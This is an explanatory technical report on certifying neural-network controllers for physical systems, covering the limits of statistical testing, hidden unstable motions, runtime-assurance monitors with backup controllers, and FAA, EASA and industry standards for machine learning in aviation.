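Each repaired controller for the Burgers-type flow succeeded in all 100 runs, so the upper limit on its probability of failure is 3% at 95% confidence. With one failure in 100 runs, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

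Engineers can vary the uncertain quantities from run to run. Suppose each simulated run of the mass uses a random delay between 0 and 0.4 seconds. A is unstable when the delay is above 0.38 seconds, which would happen in about 5% of runs, so 100 runs would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one unstable case. But even at 0.4 seconds the oscillation takes nearly a minute to double, so a ten-second run would probably look acceptable.

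The rule also assumes that the test conditions match those in use and that nobody changes the controller afterwards. Choosing among many candidates also makes it less reliable. If an engineer tests 20 controllers that each fail in 3% of runs, the chance that at least one passes all 100 runs is 62%.

Engineers cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates by testing the real machine. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand computers, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, could cover those hours in about four months, but the result would then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

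### Bad motions behind good averages

A good average over random runs can hide motions that never settle. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, examined controllers for two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. One pendulum controller was a short published formula. In a simulator with steps of 0.05 seconds, it scored −150 on average over 100 runs, almost the same as the −149 of a deep network. (The best possible score is 0.)

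Cyranka and colleagues then kept the step size but changed the numerical scheme that advances the simulation. The formula's average fell to −703, while the network's was −138. They proved that under the formula the pendulum can repeat the same motion forever without settling upright, and that such motions exist under both schemes with steps as short as 0.001 seconds. The motions are therefore probably a property of the pendulum itself, and the original, coarser simulation hid them.

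An evolutionary algorithm searches for these motions by varying the starting state to make the total penalty as large as possible. Newton's method then looks for a nearby motion that repeats exactly, and interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, proves that this motion exists.

The worst motions that Cyranka and colleagues proved to exist occur with controllers that are either formulas or networks of 10 or 25 neurons. For a deep network, they proved only small oscillations of the cart. But when they halved the cart's time step, their search found a run in which the deep network scored −396,075 on a measure that also penalises speed. The network had averaged 761 out of a possible 1,000 in 100 ordinary runs at the same step. They couldn't prove that the bad run exists because the enclosures became too wide.

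Such a search gives no failure rate, and the worst starting state may be one that the machine never reaches.

### A monitor and a backup controller

Engineers can also let an unproved network control the machine if a monitor tracks the state and switches to a simpler, verified controller when needed. The switch must happen before the state leaves the region in which the verified controller is safe. This approach is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. The safety controller on Pan and colleagues' car had a similar role.

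The proof has to cover the backup controller and the moment of the switch. Suppose the track ends 1 m either side of the target, and the reference controller is the backup. Under this controller, V = x² + 1.4xv + v² never rises, and every state with V ≤ 0.51 is on the track. The backup therefore keeps the machine on the track if it takes over in any state with √V up to 0.71.

The monitor must switch before √V reaches 0.71, whatever the network does between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the motor can deliver up to 2 N in either direction. Inside the set, the reference command is at most 1 N, so the network's command differs from it by at most 3 N. This limits the rise in √V to 3 per second, or 0.3 between checks, so the monitor must switch at 0.41. If it checked every 0.01 seconds, it could switch at 0.68. Sensor errors and switching time would require a further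 margin.

With C in control, this monitor would keep the mass on the track. A swing of 1 cm would grow for a little over a minute before the reference controller took over and damped it in about five seconds. C would still perform badly, and if the monitor returned control to it, the cycle would start again.

Berkenkamp and colleagues use a similar switch during learning. Their method allows exploratory commands as long as the upper bound on V for the next state keeps that state within the certified region. At the edge, the certified controller takes over. If retraining shrinks the region, they can go back to the previous controller.

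If the certified region is small, the monitor often switches to the backup, so the network is in control for little of the time. The monitor can also fail if it uses the same sensor as the network, since a false LiDAR reading could cause errors in both. The backup's proof also depends on a plant model. On the two-part mass, a monitor that replaced A with the reference controller would make a stable loop unstable.

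## What do certification authorities and standards ask for?

Aviation authorities' rules on oscillation long predate proposals to fly aircraft with neural networks, and they apply regardless of what computes the commands. Newer documents on machine learning add requirements for the data, the training and the trained network, but most of these documents are guidance or drafts.

### Damping and margins

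In 14 CFR 25.181, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets damping requirements for large aircraft flying between 13% above the reference stall speed and the highest allowable speed. A short-period oscillation, in which the nose pitches up and down over a few seconds, must be "heavily damped" both when the pilot lets go of the controls and when the pilot holds them still. A Dutch roll, in which the aircraft yaws and rolls from side to side, must be "positively damped" with the controls free, and pilots must be able to control it without exceptional skill. CustomsMobile's *Dynamic stability*, last checked in February 2026, reproduces the regulation's text.

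Other aircraft have similar rules. eCFR's *Dynamic stability* requires positive damping of short-period oscillations in large helicopters, and eCFR's *Stability* requires short-period and Dutch roll stability in small aeroplanes.

The rule for large aircraft gives no damping ratio. A requirement to be "positively damped" would exclude network C from controlling the mass on the track, but not network A, whose damping ratio is 0.2. Whether A is "heavily damped" would be a matter of judgement, but few engineers would describe its 53% overshoot that way.

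The US military specification for flight control systems, MIL-F-9490D (1975), sets numerical stability margins. At normal operating speeds, for motions between 0.06 cycles per second and the frequency of the airframe's first vibration mode, the loop must stay stable if its gain rises or falls by 6 decibels (a factor of two) or its phase shifts by 45° either way. For faster motions, the margins are 8 decibels and 60°, because models are less accurate at high frequencies. The margins must hold for the worst permitted loading of the aircraft, and the analysis must include the main nonlinearities. But the specification varies only one feedback path at a time, so it can miss the combined changes that disk margins cover.

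MIL-DTL-9490E, the Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), replaced this version and is itself inactive for new designs. New designs use AS94900, SAE International's *Aerospace* (2007).

The mass oscillates at about 0.16 cycles per second, so the 1975 requirement for it would be 6 decibels and 45°. The reference controller, A and B all tolerate any change in gain, but their phase margins differ:

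| Controller | MSE on the slow records | Phase margin | At least 45°? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 65° | yes |
| A | 0.0001 | 23° | no |
| B | 0.0004 | 65° | yes |
| C | 0.000225 | none, unstable | no |

Only the network with the highest validation error passes. The specification also allows small residual oscillations up to a separate limit. The network with the fine ripple in velocity, which keeps the mass swinging by less than 2 mm, might therefore be acceptable even though its equilibrium is unstable.

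### Why software rules fit a network badly

Developers of airborne software normally follow the DO-178C standard. They write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements and trace the code back to them. They then run tests until they have exercised the code's structure. The amount of evidence required depends on the design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

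In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why this approach breaks down for neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from its training data, and engineers can't trace an individual weight to a requirement. Coverage is also uninformative, because almost any input exercises every neuron, so a single test can reach 100%.

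The mass shows both problems. The reference controller and networks A, B and C can all run on the same line of code:

û = −k₁(x − r) − k₂v + k₃

One test executes the whole line, whichever controller it implements. A safe controller and a dangerous one differ in the value of k₂, and a code review that treats k₂ as data will not find the difference. An engineer checking three numbers could still notice that k₂ is −0.1 when it should be 1.4, but nobody could notice a wrong value among the 277,473 parameters of the virtual sensor in the turbulent channel.

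Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers train networks on powerful computers and then run them on small ones in the aircraft, where the results can differ slightly. They say earlier industry studies concluded that traditional methods are not enough on their own. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its chief adviser on machine learning, also warns that safety "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

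### Which documents are binding

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. It affects aviation through the EU's aviation safety law, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to supplement with detailed rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 (EASA, 2026), and describes it as detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would build these specifications into the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

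Until those rules exist, developers can work from EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024). It covers AI that assists humans (Level 1) and human–AI teaming (Level 2), though EASA states that it is not "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can still refer to it in a particular project through a Certification Review Item, which records how the applicant will deal with a new certification issue. EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 in June that adds advanced automation (Level 3) and reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August.

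The FAA has worked in the opposite direction, from individual projects towards general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, and the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence for each project in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach standards-first and the American one applications-first.

The two approaches could converge in a standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Its working group planned to release a first version in mid-2026 that covers only levels C and D, because members couldn't agree on guidance for A or B. The FAA and EASA can accept such a standard as a way of meeting the law, as they do with DO-178C, though the standard itself isn't law.

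For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI components. Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, quotes the standard's statement that detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk are "not possible". Developers instead build an assurance argument for their own project. Two older standards still apply. ISO 26262 covers whether a function works as specified, and ISO 21448 covers whether the specified function is safe enough.

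ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety more generally, including industrial machinery. Its subjects include AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. ISO and IEC began work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this material into requirements. A report on the website of the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, reviews TR 5469 alongside ISO/PAS 8800.

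| Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.181 | in force | yes, for large aircraft under US rules |
| AS94900 | active standard | if a contract or authority calls for it |
| EU AI Act | in force since 2024, in phases | yes |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | proposal | no |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | guidance | no, but EASA can apply it to a project |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | consultation draft | no |
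| FAA roadmap | strategy | no |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | first release planned for mid-2026 | only if authorities adopt it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | published specification | voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | published technical report | no, informative only |

### Scores and the operating domain

EASA's concept papers require developers to choose performance metrics and check the network against them on independent data that reflect operating conditions. The FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model to industry:

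- its precision
- its behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its output
- its sensitivity to changes in the input
- the completeness of the data

Applicants have to turn these into requirements for their own system and show that the deployed system meets them.

Precision, expected error and confidence are close relatives of validation error, and C does well on all three if the data are the slow records. EASA also wants "quantifiable generalization bounds", in Bezzecchi and colleagues' words, meaning limits on how much worse a network may do on new data. A simple example is Hoeffding's inequality. Draw N test states independently from the operating conditions, and suppose the squared error always lies between 0 and M. Then, with 95% confidence,

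true MSE ≤ measured MSE + M·√(ln 20/(2N))

C's largest squared error on the slow motion is about 0.00045. With 10,000 test states, this makes the last term 0.0000055, so C's true MSE is at most about 0.00023. This bound is correct and very tight, but C still destabilises the mass. The bound holds only for new states from the same distribution, and C soon drives the mass into states outside it.

The definition of the operating domain therefore matters more than the bound. EASA and the FAA expect the developer to state the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the data cover them. If the stated domain for the mass includes all speeds up to 1 m/s, and the data are spread evenly over it, the MSE becomes 0.33 for A, 0.0004 for B and 0.75 for C. A developer who derives the domain from the old controller's logs would miss these errors. Even complete coverage of the domain would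 not reveal the ripple in velocity or a one-second delay.

Sensitivity is more promising because it concerns the network's slopes, but an upper limit alone would favour the wrong network. When velocity changes by 1 m/s, the command changes by 1.4 N under the reference controller, 0.4 N under A and 0.1 N under C. A limit of 1.5 would exclude the ripple, whose slope reaches 3.4, but allow C. To exclude C as well, the requirement needs a minimum and a sign, such as a velocity slope between −2 and −1. These bounds have to come from an analysis of the loop.

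### Stability and tests of the whole system

The robustness objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe include resilience to small changes in the input. This resilience limits how far the network's output can move, but it doesn't ensure that the aircraft returns to steady flight. The FAA's six characteristics also omit closed-loop stability, but its roadmap keeps the existing aviation rules and adds new methods only where the old ones are clearly insufficient. A neural flight controller would therefore have to meet the existing requirements for damping as well as the new ones for its data and training.

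The UK's Military Aviation Authority gives similar advice. In its guidance notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), it asks developers who replace an existing system with AI to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable.

EASA and the SAE–EUROCAE working group describe the development of a neural network as a W-shaped process. In the usual V-shaped process, engineers work down from the system's requirements to its parts, then back up through tests of the parts to tests of the system. The W adds a second V for collecting data, training the network and verifying it. The working group also wants developers to show that the network keeps its performance when they move it to the aircraft's computer. They have to check this on the integrated system, because tests of separate parts can't show it. Such a check could catch a late command,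 for example.

The FAA thinks the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. EASA is mainly worried about timing, because it needs the standard to support its own rulemaking.

Formal methods remain optional. EASA is exploring them, along with runtime monitors and automatic test-case generation, as acceptable ways to show compliance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report from FAA-sponsored research on verification methods, reports that it is still unclear how to certify applications such as autonomous flight control with confidence.

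### Learning has to stop before approval

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Its first approvals will cover only fixed networks. EASA's current guidance also focuses on supervised learning that ends before the network enters service, and the 2025 proposal leaves reinforcement learning for later. The Military Aviation Authority recommends fixed models and expects adaptive systems in safety functions to bring "significant certification challenges".

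This would rule out Lippi's remedy for the joint, a network that keeps learning while it controls. Cavallazzi and colleagues' remedy for the turbulent channel fits better, because they retrained the network between runs and could freeze the last version before approval. Any later retraining would produce a different network that needs its own evidence. EASA also requires an analysis of the effects of changing the computer that runs the network.

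Actuators wear and loads change even when a network's weights are fixed, so EASA advises authorities to ask how an operator will detect declining performance and drifting data after deployment.

### The nearest approved case

None of these documents describes an approved neural network that directly controls an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first approvals of machine learning applications by the end of 2025, but EASA's 2026 conference paper doesn't mention any. Fanoodi and colleagues' network adjusted the gains of a real steam-temperature controller, but they report a field test, not a certification.

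The closest case is a cruise altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace. A small neural network suggests the best altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins described the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process to the FAA, and provided test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. Collins chose this function, which is at level D, because the risk was low.

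The network has no authority over the controls. A poor suggestion might waste fuel, but the pilot can ignore it, and the next suggestion doesn't depend on rapid feedback between the network and the aircraft. Offline testing suits such a function much better than it suits a controller. The case sets a precedent for the paperwork of approving a trained network, but offers little guidance on how to show that a network stabilises a control loop.

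Some unapproved projects come closer to controlling the aircraft. EASA tested its guidance on an automatic taxiing system with Boeing and a visual landing guidance system with Daedalean, a Swiss company. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) covers the most critical system, presenting a safety argument for a learned system at the highest assurance level. It is a research study that uses the system to test a method of argument.

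### Proof or limited authority

The case for formal proof rests on the limits of testing. The Military Aviation Authority agrees that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". It recommends designing the system to depend less on the network, for example by adding safety monitors built with traditional techniques, but it doesn't ask for a proof about the network.

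Others think current methods can be extended to cover neural networks. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, an engineer who describes the Collins project, argues that industry doesn't need to "reinvent assurance". Ford would verify a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whether it runs on a neural network or conventional code. This is reasonable for an advisory system whose outputs can be checked one by one. But a controller's behaviour includes every motion it could cause, and the examples in earlier sections failed in motions that nobody had tested.

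Limiting the network's authority avoids part of this difficulty. Suppose the reference controller drives the mass and a network may add at most 0.1 N in either direction. By the bound given earlier, a mass that starts at rest on its target then stays within 0.11 m of it, whatever the network outputs. The proof concerns only the reference controller and the limit, so the network can be any size and the engineer can replace it without repeating the proof.

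Limiting the network's output protects the loop only partly. Suppose the network adds C's error, 1.5v, cut off at 0.1 N. Close to the target, this addition is still stronger than the reference controller's damping, so a small swing grows until the limit takes effect. The mass then oscillates by about 8 cm either side of the target for as long as the network is on. It stays within the safe range, but the loop would fail a requirement for positive damping. A low limit also restricts how much the network can contribute. If the network needed to add 2 N, the bound on the mass's distance from the target would be 2.2 m, but the track in the monitor example ends after 1 m.

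Formal proof, by contrast, can cover a network with full authority, but current tools handle only small networks and few state variables. Both approaches depend on a model of the plant.

Regulators have so far kept networks out of the most critical functions. EASA will initially accept no machine learning in components at level A or B. It also does not automatically relax the requirements for a network that is part of a larger system, so developers must meet the full requirements of whatever level the safety assessment assigns to the network. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the 2025 proposal classifies systems by their authority and adjusts the required assurance to their effect on safety. A monitor can therefore help a network qualify only if the safety assessment shows that the monitor reduces the harm the network could do.
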